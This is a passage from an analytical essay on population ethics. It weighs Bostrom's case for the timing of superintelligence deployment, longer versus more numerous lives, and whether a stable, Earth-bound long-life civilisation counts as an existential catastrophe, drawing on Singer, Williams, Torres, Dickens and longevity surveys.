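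Whether a 90-day wait can reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points depends on how high the risk is at the start and how quickly safety research advances. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the wait is worthwhile when the starting risk is above about 7%. Bostrom expects faster progress just after a system first becomes available, because researchers can then study the system itself. In some of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months. At that rate, a 90-day wait would be worthwhile even with a starting risk of 1% (own calculations).

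He therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Such results are easy to get wrong. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, and an August 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. This is a fair criticism of considering only whether to build AI now or never. Even if a 50% risk were worth taking when the only alternative was to give up on AI, it would be foolish to take it when a few months of work could reduce it to 40%.

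People will also disagree about delays because some are much more likely than others to die while waiting. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.02% chance of dying in 90 days, roughly a tenth of the average, and so gains from a 90-day delay that reduces the risk of catastrophe by as little as 0.02 percentage points (own calculation). A person with terminal cancer might die before the same delay ends. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours moving faster, since the old, sick and poor have the least to lose and the least time left.

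### Would the same sum justify killing 97% of people?

If all that matters is the average number of years people get, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no different from a certainty that 97% of people die. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of the population killed. One reader pointed out in the online discussion that killing most people would then count as an improvement if the survivors lived long enough. For example, killing about 8 billion people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42 (own calculation), but almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

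The reader went further and argued that the gamble is worse than the atrocity for anyone who cares at all about what comes later, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble would very probably leave nobody alive.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis would be highly misleading. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. These are good reasons to reject the massacre, but they don't justify the gamble, because they don't address the point that even a small group of survivors would have a future that extinction would rule out. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death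 of 10% of people, and that many people would consider extinction worse.

The objection succeeds against using life expectancy as a rule for choosing, but it is much weaker against the claim that 1,400 years of good life would be a huge benefit to each person who got them. We can believe that a kidney transplant is worth a great deal to the patient without believing that a surgeon may take the kidney from a passerby.

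### What people want besides years

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future generations and for mostly counting people's wellbeing rather than what they want. He guesses that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, most people either value the extra centuries very little or care about things the model omits.

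He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without informed consent. He thinks consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. This argument is more about who may impose the risk than about how good the outcome would be.

Many people want their children and grandchildren to flourish, including grandchildren who don't exist yet. Bostrom suggests that among people alive today, this concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for the sake of the young and the young might accept more haste for the sake of their grandparents. That reasoning doesn't cover anyone born later.

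Another reader reran Bostrom's timing model on the assumption that people will give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the future safer. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The wait was at least four years in every case tested. A fairly modest concern for descendants can therefore outweigh the case for speed, because the first few years of waiting reduce living people's life expectancy so little.

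Bostrom acknowledges such concerns. He says that he treats the interests of existing people as one part of a more complicated view, not as the correct standard, and that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this is too convenient, because Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusion whenever someone challenges it, while policymakers who read the paper may still act on it. That is a reasonable worry about how people will use the argument, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the argument.

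### If ordinary medicine gets there anyway

The 97% figure also holds only if people will have normal lifespans unless someone builds superintelligence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that other research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, stops ageing in time for everyone now alive. Their average remaining life without superintelligence is then 0.3 × 1,400 + 0.7 × 40, or 448 years, and the break-even risk drops to 68%. With a 50% chance, it drops to about 49% (own calculations, with invented probabilities).

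Bostrom considers a case where death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 before anyone deploys superintelligence. If superintelligence is available immediately and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate of 1.5%. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one critic in the online discussion considered a serious gap. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, and agreed that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

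This objection weakens the case for taking risks much more than the case for the outcome. If biologists stop ageing without superintelligence, people still get their 1,400 years, and the stable long-life future is just as good for them. But they have less reason to risk developing superintelligence to reach it.

More troublingly, the extra years could be bad. Bostrom's formula works only if the quality of life after superintelligence is positive. If cruel rulers make life worse than death, a person who can't escape or die suffers for 1,400 years instead of 40, which is 35 times as much misery. A longer life multiplies suffering as well as happiness, so even someone who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to consider who will hold political power.

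### Would the living lose much if society stopped growing?

If the stable long-life future goes well and its people are free and reasonably happy, it may be close to the best outcome for them. To find out, we have to compare it with a society that gives them the same good start and then keeps growing.

If growth could only add wealth, the running example would be near-best for its first inhabitants in Jones's model with γ at 2. In that model, a person who consumes as much as the average American does today has 86% of the highest wellbeing that any amount of consumption could provide. The share passes 90% once consumption is 43% higher, and reaches 99% at ten times today's US average (own calculations). A society with no poverty and advanced AI could easily be that rich before it stopped growing. Its people would lose more by stopping if every doubling of consumption were equally valuable,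 because wellbeing would then have no ceiling. In that case, a society a hundred times richer than the US would provide 1.8 times as much wellbeing per year (own calculation).

The answer changes if growth would also make people live longer, for example by preventing most fatal accidents. Suppose growth raised life expectancy to 14,000 years. Someone who counts every year equally would then get only a tenth as much from the stable society as from growth. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year would get 98% as much, because they hardly care what happens after the first few centuries (own calculations).

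People who care only about those alive today can disagree about how good the stable long-life future is, even if they agree on all the facts. Someone who is impatient, or who thinks a few centuries of life are plenty, can reasonably call it close to the best outcome. Someone who would want their ten-thousandth year as much as their tenth should be very unhappy that research stopped when it did. They might still prefer the stable future to a risky attempt at something better, because they would be risking 1,400 years of life.

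The last of the people alive today would probably die within about 32,000 years (own calculation). If only they count, a society that lasts 50,000 years is as good as one that lasts a billion.

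## Whether longer lives are better than more lives

Once everyone alive today has died, the stable long-life future contains only people born later. There are far fewer of them than there would be if people died sooner, because long lives leave less room for new people. It isn't obvious that fewer, longer lives are better than more, shorter ones.

In a stable population, births equal deaths, and yearly births equal the population divided by life expectancy. The table (own calculation) compares the running example with a similar society whose people live 73 years, today's world average.

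| 10 billion people | Life expectancy 73 | Life expectancy 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Births per year | 137 million | 7 million |
| Deaths per day | 375,000 | 20,000 |
| People born in a billion years | 137 million billion | 7 million billion |
| Years lived in a billion years | 10 billion billion | 10 billion billion |

Both societies contain the same number of years of life, but about nineteen times as many people get to live in the one with shorter lives. If a year is equally good in both, the two are equally good on the total view, and long lifespans add nothing to the running example's score.

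Couples in both societies have about two children on average, since that keeps a population steady. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, though, a typical couple would have only those two children in more than a thousand years.

Longer lives conflict with more lives when the population is fixed. Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, argue that slower ageing would give more years to the same number of people. They expect the world's population to peak and then shrink later this century, so longer lives would only slow the decline. They use the example of a 20-year delay in ageing. If people instead lived 1,400 years, with 137 million births a year, the population would climb to about 192 billion (own calculation), and many of those people might have to live beyond Earth.

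### Singer's pill

In "Research into Aging" (1991), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined a pill that slows ageing from middle age and lengthens the average life from about 75 years to about 150. Russell Blackford, a critic of Singer's argument, describes the scenario in a 2009 post for IEET, a think tank concerned with new technologies. The extra years are well worth living but slightly less happy than the first 75, because people have the health of today's sixty- or seventy-year-olds and life may have lost some of its freshness. Resources are limited, so only half as many people can be born if the pill exists.

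Suppose each of the first 75 years of a life is worth 10 units of wellbeing and each later year is worth 9. Two people who live 75 years each, one after the other, get 1,500 units between them, while one person who takes the pill and lives to 150 gets 1,425 (own calculation, with invented values). Singer concluded that we should not develop the pill, because it would lower total wellbeing. It would also lower average happiness at any moment. Yet the person who takes it has a far better life than either of the other two, who get 750 units each.

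With the same values, the running example has about 9.5% less wellbeing than the society of 73-year lives, because only 5% of its inhabitants are under 73 at any time (own calculation). Even if the society with shorter lives were a best feasible future, the running example would still only just count as near-best.

### Replies to Singer

Singer's conclusion depends on later years being worse, and they might not be. *Is death bad?* (2018) reports researcher Anders Sandberg's point that people who live longer "waste" a smaller share of their lives on early childhood and on ill health at the end. The first five years take up 7% of a 73-year life and less than 0.4% of a 1,400-year one (own calculation). In the running example, health doesn't decline with age, so the loss of freshness is the only remaining reason for later years to be worse. How much that matters depends on what wellbeing is.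 A second Olympic gold medal may be as thrilling on the day as the first, but it probably doesn't make the winner twice as satisfied with life.

Deaths may also do harm that Singer's total leaves out. People who die at 73 leave plans unfinished and families grieving, and the society with shorter lives has nineteen times as many deaths. This harm would cancel the 9.5% loss if each death were as bad, for the person and the mourners together, as losing about seven good years (own calculation), and that is plausible.

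Others reply that nobody has a claim to be born. Singer himself later mentioned a similar reason for preferring fewer, longer lives, which is that only people who have been born know what death takes from them (*Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?*, The Moscow Times, 2012). Blackford argues in the IEET post that benevolence means wanting whatever lives there are to go well, rather than wanting as many happy years as possible, so a benevolent person would vote for the pill.

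This reply is strong for people who already exist, but nearly everyone in the running example is also merely possible today. They have no claim to be born either, and so no claim to be born into a society with long lives. Once they exist, however, they will have interests, and each of them, on reaching 73, would have as good a reason to want more life as anyone now alive. A society that decided case by case would probably keep choosing longer lives, even if its members thought a society with more births was equally good overall.

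Many people feel that extending a happy life is better than creating a new one, even when total wellbeing is the same. In *Extension and replacement*, Masny (2025) writes that a fully compelling justification for this view is hard to find in the literature, and offers a new one.

The philosopher Douglas MacLean rejects the feeling, at least for people who have had a full life. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, compares two equally large populations, one whose members live 80 healthy years and one whose members live 100. MacLean thinks the shorter-lived population is probably better, because it has more young people and newcomers, who bring fresh ideas, music and food. (They may also help opinions change faster.) The extra 20 years are pleasant for those who get them, but in MacLean's view they don't make a full life more valuable, just as a third week in Spain doesn't improve a holiday that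 was complete after two.

That argument works much better for 20 extra years than for 1,300. MacLean grants that a stay of three months or a year would be a different kind of trip, with different goals. He also grants that late achievements count when they reveal something new, as Manet's last flower paintings did. Someone with 1,300 more years could train for several new careers and would have plenty of time to do something unlike anything they had done before.

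### How the verdict depends on the view of population

Suppose 1,400 years of life can go either to one person or to twenty people who live 70 years each. A 70-year life is worth 10 units. The 1,400-year life is worth 90 units rather than 200, because lifetime wellbeing rises more slowly than length. (The curve that Bostrom borrows from health economics gives almost the same figure, 92.)

On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only by the amount its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse. The table uses a critical level of 8 (own calculation, with invented values).

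| View | Twenty 70-year lives | One 1,400-year life | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 20 × 10 = 200 | 90 | The twenty short lives |
| Critical-level view | 20 × (10 − 8) = 40 | 90 − 8 = 82 | The long life |
| Person-affecting view, if one person is already alive | 10 for that person | 90 for that person | The long life |
| Person-affecting view, if all of them would be new and different people | Nobody to count | Nobody to count | Neither |

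The result for the total view counts against the running example. Forethought points out that if lifetime wellbeing rises more slowly than length, having a small number of very long lives could mean losing most of the value. On Bostrom's curve, a constant population of 10 billion people with 1,400-year lives has only 46% as much wellbeing as one with 73-year lives over the same period (own calculation, treating everyone as living exactly the average). If the society with shorter lives is feasible, the running example is not even mostly-great.

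But the same curve implies that a society whose members all died at ten would have 68% more wellbeing than one whose members lived to 73 (own calculation), which almost nobody believes. A person who dies at ten has had little chance to use what they learned as a child, so lifetime wellbeing must rise faster than lifespan for at least the first few decades. On the total view with a fixed population, the best lifespan is the one with the most wellbeing per year lived, so lives should get longer while an extra year adds more wellbeing than the average of the years before it. Singer's pill fails this test because its extra years are worth 9 when the average is 10. We don't know whether a healthy person's 500th year would fail it too.

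Longer lives do better on the critical-level view because it subtracts the critical level once per life, however long the life is. This holds only up to a point. If the critical level equals the wellbeing of a 73-year life and wellbeing follows Bostrom's curve, the ideal lifespan is about 450 years, and a society of 1,400-year lives has 89% as much value as one at the ideal (own calculation). On this ground alone, that society would fall just short of near-best.

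A critical level that high is hard to defend. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius explains why in *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008), using the example of a couple with one child. They can either give the child 80 very good years, or have a second child who gets 80 such years while the first gets only 41. Most people would choose to give the one child all 80 years, but on the critical-level view that is better only if the critical level is above 41 very good years. Adding a life of 40 very good years then makes the world worse. Adding 142 such lives would be worse than adding one life as bad as 100 very good years are good (own calculation). Arrhenius calls such results sadistic and rejects the view because of them.

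Critical-level views also depend on what counts as one life. Thornley illustrates this weakness in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* with an imaginary machine that replaces a man's cells and psychological traits with those of a woman called Leah, a few more at each setting. At some setting he stops being the same person, so there are two lives and the critical level applies twice. Replacing a few more cells can therefore make the outcome much worse. Someone who lives 1,400 years might change that much over time. At 1,300, they might remember nothing of being 30 and share none of the beliefs they held then. If the long life in the table counted as twenty consecutive lives worth 10 units each, its value on the critical-level view would fall from 82 to 40, the same as for the twenty short lives (own calculation).

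On a milder version of the person-affecting view, which Arrhenius calls comparativism, everyone's wellbeing counts, but an outcome is also worse if someone in it is worse off than they could have been. In the example, choosing the twenty short lives makes the existing person 80 units worse off. Subtracting this harm from the total of 200 leaves 120, which is still more than 90. The harm would have to count more than about 1.4 times as much as ordinary wellbeing for the long life to be better (own calculation). If the harm counted infinitely more, sparing one existing person a pinprick could matter more than giving any number of future people wonderful lives instead of barely tolerable ones.

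Comparativism gives no special support to long lives for people who exist in only one of the two futures. In the running example, that is practically everyone after the first few generations.

### Would very long lives become tedious?

Singer expected life to lose some of its freshness, but Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would lose all of it. The title refers to a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and refuses to take the elixir again.

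Williams thought that people need some desires strong enough to give them a reason to stay alive. Wanting to raise a child or finish a great project can do this, while wanting a comfortable bed matters only if you are going to be alive anyway. An immortal with a fixed character would eventually fulfil or exhaust all such desires. If the immortal's character kept changing, new ones might arise, but the original person would have little reason to look forward to the life of someone so different.

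John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that only some pleasures run out. If you climb a mountain to prove to yourself that you can, you may have no reason to climb it again. But people want good food, sex, music and prayer again after a while. A life that mixed and spaced out such pleasures might never become boring. MacLean agrees that someone who waits long enough between readings of *Pride and Prejudice* need never lose interest in living.

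Fischer's reply shows that people could happily go on living, which is enough to make longer life good for them. But MacLean also thinks that repeated pleasures make no difference to how valuable a full life is. Someone can therefore accept Fischer's reply and still doubt that the ninth century of life is worth as much as the first, or that the extra centuries are worth as much as the lives of the nineteen people who could have lived instead.

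Williams argued against an endless life, and lives in the running example are finite. But Makropulos stopped prolonging her life at 342, an age that 78% of people in the running example would reach (own calculation). If people were free to stop and all did so at 300, life expectancy would be only about 270 years, and there would be room for 37 million births a year instead of 7 million (own calculation). That freedom would partly solve the problem of tedium. A life expectancy of 1,400 years therefore implies either that most people still want to live after many centuries, or that they aren't allowed to stop.

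Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world where technology has solved practical problems and people have nothing they need to do. He distinguishes feeling bored from leading a monotonous life. Advanced technology could remove the feeling by changing people's brains, so that somebody could watch the same sunset for centuries with delight, but that life might still not be interesting. Purpose raises a similar difficulty, since there is little point in working for a result that machines can produce better. Bostrom suggests that people could adopt purposes deliberately, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. They could also find purposes in relationships and traditions, where it matters who does something, such as keeping a promise to a friend, which a machine can't do for them.

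The running example fits this solution poorly because it still has practical problems, such as fatal accidents, but nobody is inventing anything to solve them. An engineer with a thousand years to live might find that more discouraging than a world where everything had already been done.

But a lack of new technology wouldn't make every life dull, because things can be new to a person without being new to the world. Someone born in the 900-millionth year could still fall in love or learn the cello for the first time. If one person in a million wrote a book worth reading each year, 10 billion people would produce 10,000 of them annually, far more than anyone could read (own calculation, with an invented rate). The people who would lose most are those who want to discover something nobody has ever known, or to see how the world will be different in 500 years.

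Stagnation strengthens Singer's argument. In a society that keeps changing, a person's 800th year may bring experiences that didn't exist in their 80th. In a stagnant one, old people repeat more of their experiences, while everything is still new to each newborn. If freshness matters a lot, a stagnant society has more reason to make room for births.

### What people say they want

Most people want to live longer than they can expect to, but not vastly longer. Pew Research Center surveyed 8,750 American adults in September 2025 for *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91*, and only 29% said they would like to reach 100.

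Many more people say they want very long lives if good health is guaranteed. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 people whether they wished to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. With both mental and physical youthfulness guaranteed, 80% chose 120 or more, including 42% who chose to live indefinitely. With only one of the two guaranteed, 65% chose 85. These researchers want more funding for work on ageing. They found a smaller effect in the same direction in a second survey of 1,500 people, in which 74% wanted to reach at least 120 with guaranteed health and 57% without it.

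This may explain why an earlier survey was so discouraging. In 2013, 56% of Americans told Pew Research Center they would not want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or more, and 38% said they would. Pew had deliberately left vague how healthy people would be at that age.

Good health doesn't persuade everyone, though. In a survey of about 900 American adults reported by Futurism, about 33% said they would take a pill to live forever at their current age, 42% said they would not, and 25% were unsure. In the Oxford Longevity Project's *The Global Longevity Survey*, 37.4% of respondents wished to live forever and the same share did not. The share who wanted a long life ranged from 16.4% in Japan to 54.9% in India.

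The newest surveys show that people are less sure about the benefits to society. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reported in August that 61% of 1,000 American adults would pause their biological age if they could. Only 41% thought treatments that let people live beyond 150 would be very or somewhat beneficial to society, and a quarter disagreed. In July 2026, the Russian pollster FOM (ФОМ) asked 1,500 people, in an open question, what advantages humanity would gain if average lifespans rose to, say, 120 or 150 years. *Увеличение продолжительности жизни* ("Increasing life expectancy") reports that 68% saw none or gave no answer. Overpopulation was the drawback mentioned most often, but by only 13%.

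None of these surveys included a choice between longer lives and more lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) describes an unpublished study that did, in which 198 members of the British public chose between possible future worlds.

| World with longer lives | World with more people | Share choosing longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million people living 100 years | 64 million living 75 years | 69% |
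| 2 million people living 200 years | 64 million living 100 years | 52% |
| 2 million people living 200 years | 8 million living 150 years | 36% |

In the first choice, most people gave up an enormous amount of total life so that fewer people could each live 25 years longer. Hardly anyone who held the total view would do that. But the preference for longer lives began to reverse once people were living to 150, which suggests that many respondents considered a certain lifespan enough. The sample was small, and the longest lives offered were a seventh as long as those in the running example.

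People may also be reluctant to accept the limits on having children that long lives would require. In McKeever's survey, only 20% would accept stricter limits in exchange for lifespans beyond 120. In the running example, a couple who had two children in their thirties could expect to live more than a thousand years afterwards, and most such couples could never have a third.

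## What is lost if civilisation stops expanding

In the running example, few children can be born because the population never exceeds 10 billion and never leaves Earth. A society that kept settling new planets could have both long lives and large families. On the total view, expansion matters far more than the choice between longer lives and more lives on Earth, because other stars could support vastly more people than Earth ever will.

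### How many people could live elsewhere

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster contains roughly ten million million (10¹³) stars. If each could support 10 billion biological humans, 10²³ people could be alive at once, which is 10¹³ times the population of the running example.

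Bostrom reached a much larger number by supposing that people could exist as software. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so each star could power 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lived for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. With only biological humans, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

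Both figures assume technology nobody has built, and 10 billion people per star is a guess. But the argument depends only on the number being huge. If the biological estimate were a million times too high, the supercluster could still hold ten million times as many people as the running example (own calculation).

Bostrom points out that the argument also works just as well if wellbeing consists of close relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty rather than pleasure. The argument is simplest if a good life counts the same however many other people are living well and whenever it takes place. But Bostrom adds that the conclusion still holds with some discounting of the future, and that only a significant part of what makes the world good has to keep adding up as the population grows.

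Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than expanding sooner, because galaxies last for billions of years and a late start wastes only a small part of that time. On his figures, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss caused by delay, but according to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use it for the loss from never expanding at all. The running example involves this second, larger loss, since its civilisation never expands.

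### When a healthy world counts as a catastrophe

In 2013, Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four kinds:

- Extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets near technological maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is irredeemably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then permanently ruins them.

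The running example seems to be a case of permanent stagnation, because its people stop inventing while accidents still kill 20,000 of them a day. A future can fall into this category even if nobody dies early or suffers. The category is not unique to Bostrom. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that this definition also covers technological and social stagnation.

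It is less clear what counts as destroying potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The choice matters for a society that could leave Earth but never wants to. Its people could still settle the galaxy, so they may have suffered no catastrophe under the first definition. They may have suffered one under the second, because expected value depends on what they will probably do, which is stay on Earth.

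A simple division into catastrophes and everything else also hides large differences. Bostrom has suggested, as a rule of thumb, that altruists should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If stagnation is a catastrophe, then neither the running example nor extinction is OK, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The gamble-based scale at least gives the running example its own score. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Bostrom's rule on different grounds, arguing that many other ways of improving the long-term future could be about as valuable as preventing existential catastrophes.

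### Torres's counterexample

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks it is a mistake to call a good world a catastrophe. Torres's paper *Is Existential Risk a Useless Category?* (2020) describes a world in which technology advances for one more decade. Researchers cure Alzheimer's, diabetes and heart disease and find new ways to prevent large outbreaks of infectious disease. Life expectancy reaches 95 worldwide, and the population settles at around 8 billion. Progress then stops, and conditions stay the same for a billion years, until the brightening sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

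About 84 million billion people would live in this world before it ended (own calculation), with more opportunities to fulfil themselves than any earlier generation. By Bostrom's definition, they would be living through an existential catastrophe. Torres takes this as a reason to reject the definition rather than to accept that their world is a catastrophe. If this argument is sound, it is even stronger for the running example, where people live nearly fifteen times as long.

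Torres traces the mistake to the word "potential". In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an article for Current Affairs, Torres argues that Bostrom and his allies use "potential" to mean subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species, and filling the universe with simulated people. Someone who wants none of these things has no reason to regret their absence. According to *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Torres objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a commitment to these goals. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, similarly object that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of a kind of value that most people don't share.

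Torres also fears what people might do if they accepted the numbers. Suppose we can either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit one ten-trillionth of the 10²³ people who could live in the supercluster, which is 10 billion people. A longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to the far future, should apparently choose the 10 billion. In an example Torres quotes from Häggström, a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, and a US president who weighed that risk against the number of possible future lives might decide to kill everyone in Germany.

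According to *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile New Republic review of a book by MacAskill, longtermists would judge even a peaceful and ecologically balanced paradise on Earth "a catastrophe on par with nuclear war".

### Is a tiny share a tiny amount?

Torres's paper describes the difference in value between two of its scenarios as negligible for a longtermist who holds the total view. One reader objected online that the difference might be negligible compared with the gap between either scenario and utopia without being negligible in absolute terms. Someone can believe that one person's tragedy is a negligible part of all the suffering in a decade and still care a great deal about it.

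This seems right. The running example contains 10 billion billion years of life, about 31 million times as much as everyone alive today has left (own calculation). A nuclear war that left no survivors would prevent all of it. So a longtermist who holds the total view and expects those years to be good should think the running example is immensely better than that war, even if both fall far short of what was possible.

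But the reply doesn't help when people have to choose between gambles. If a settled universe would contain 10²² times as much good as the running example, then on the total view a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the universe, with extinction otherwise, is 10 billion times as good as a guarantee of the running example (own calculation). Most people would think it mad to give up a billion good years for that chance. A defender of the total view can say that we shouldn't multiply value by such small probabilities, but then needs another rule for comparing gambles.

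Another reader agreed with Torres that the 95-year world would be no existential catastrophe, provided that its people could still leave Earth. This reader reserved the term for events that permanently push human welfare or moral values far below today's level, and would be at most "disappointed" if technology levelled off above its present level. Losing the ability to settle space would be worse, in this reader's view, because it would make extinction inevitable.

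A third reader thought the paper's title was misleading because Torres argues against Bostrom's definition of existential risk, not the broader idea. We could reserve the word "catastrophe" for extinction, collapse and tyranny. That would avoid insulting Torres's billions of healthy people by calling their future a catastrophe, but it wouldn't change how the running example compares with a best feasible future.

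The example about Germany is a weaker objection to the total view as a way of ranking outcomes. Häggström's own response is that there are things nobody may do, however much future value is at stake. One can accept that and still think a settled galaxy would be better than an empty one. People also don't need astronomical numbers to justify mass killing. One reader pointed out that there have been similar arguments about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

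### Disappointing futures

Michael Dickens, a researcher who writes about how to do the most good, avoids the word "catastrophe" but makes a similar argument about value. In 2020, he used the term "disappointing future" for one in which humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never achieves what it could have. In his main example, which is very close to the running example, the population levels off at around 10 billion, poverty ends, people become somewhat happier, and nobody settles other planets. He adds that wild animals continue to suffer so much that their misery outweighs human happiness.

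Dickens treats disappointing futures separately because people who work on existential risk usually focus on near-term disasters. *Existential risk is badly named* similarly separates extinction risks, which most moral views would prioritise reducing, from "stagnation risks", whose importance is more open to dispute.

Dickens imagines three equally likely outcomes in which humanity goes extinct, survives but stays on Earth, or populates the galaxy. He supposes that the third outcome contains a trillion times as many happy lives as the second. If we could eliminate the chance of only one of the two bad outcomes, he thinks we should eliminate staying on Earth, and that this would be a trillion times better than preventing extinction. He would even prefer to cut the chance of staying on Earth by one in a billion than to eliminate the risk of extinction.

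The arithmetic holds only if preventing extinction always leads to staying on Earth, while preventing an Earth-bound future always leads to a populated galaxy. If an Earth-bound future is worth 1 unit and a populated galaxy is worth a trillion, ending the risk of extinction is worth a third of a unit, and ending the risk of an Earth-bound future is worth a third of a trillion. Even reducing the chance of an Earth-bound future by one in a billion is worth 1,000 units, or 3,000 times as much as ending the risk of extinction (own calculation).

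But if humanity avoids extinction, it might populate the galaxy. If removing any one outcome makes the other two equally likely, preventing extinction and preventing an Earth-bound future are each worth about a sixth of a trillion units, with preventing extinction worth very slightly more (own calculation). So the example shows that an Earth-bound future would be a huge loss, but not that we should worry about it more than extinction. Dickens guesses that further work on existential risk does more good than work on disappointing futures, which he considers harder to prevent.

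He says the loss is enormous only under two moral premises, that it is good to create happy people and that each additional happy person matters as much as the last. He adds that anyone who rejects either premise must also give up the idea that the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the present.

The example also assumes that people can populate the galaxy, which some people doubt. Dickens quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who considers space overrated because it is far away, travel would strain the body, and Earth still has plenty of room. Dickens adds that people have shown little interest in living in Antarctica or on the ocean floor, which are far more convenient than Mars. But he would bet against Cowen if civilisation lasts long enough. Cowen's doubts would also have to be extremely strong to affect the running example's score. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile,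 so on the total view it includes large-scale settlement if the chance of such settlement going well is more than one in 10,000.

### The running example's share of what is possible

If people are equally happy everywhere, societies last equally long, and every star supports 10 billion people, the running example's score on the total view equals its share of the population (own calculation).

| What people settle | Number of stars | Share of people in the running example |
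|---|---|---|
| Earth and one similar planet | 1 or 2 | 1 in 2 |
| The Milky Way | about 10¹¹ | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| The Virgo Supercluster | about 10¹³ | 1 in 10¹³ |
| The reachable universe | about 10²² | 1 in 10²² |

The first row may be the most important. One additional planet with 10 billion people brings the running example down to 0.5, the minimum for a mostly-great future, and two bring it down to a third. The running example therefore fails on the total view even if nobody ever travels between galaxies or runs a mind on a computer. It would be near-best only if the best feasible population were no larger than about 11 billion (own calculation).

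The last row also shows how much a civilisation could lose by stopping later. If people filled the Milky Way and went no further, they would have settled one galaxy among billions, and their future would still score close to zero on the total view.

Published estimates of the number of reachable galaxies range from about 4 billion to about 20 billion. The lower estimate, from Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), assumes probes launched at 99% of the speed of light. It falls to under 800 million galaxies at 80% of light speed, and to little more than 100 million at 50%. Ord's higher estimate includes every galaxy we could affect by travelling or signalling at the speed of light.

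A 1% difference in speed matters because the expansion of space gradually slows a probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at 99% of light speed can reach galaxies that are now about 13 billion light years away, compared with about 16.5 billion for light. Volume rises with the cube of distance, so the greater distance nearly doubles the count. The rest of the gap, a factor of about 2.5, comes from different assumptions about the number of galaxies in each region of space (own calculations), which depends partly on how many small, faint ones we include. The running example has a negligible share under either count.

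The reachable universe is shrinking slowly. Its radius falls by about one light year each year, so around one in 5.5 billion of its galaxies becomes unreachable annually, which is three or four galaxies a year on Ord's count. If the inhabitants of the running example set out at the end of their billion years, they could still reach more than four-fifths of the galaxies that we could reach today (own calculations). Never leaving would therefore lose far more than leaving late.

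### Who rejects the conclusion

On a person-affecting view, empty galaxies are no loss, because nobody is worse off for never having lived. Bostrom accepted this in 2003. He wrote that if nobody alive today will live long enough to use distant stars, someone with this view should consider extinction a very large disaster, comparable with world poverty or disease, but not one that outweighs every other concern.

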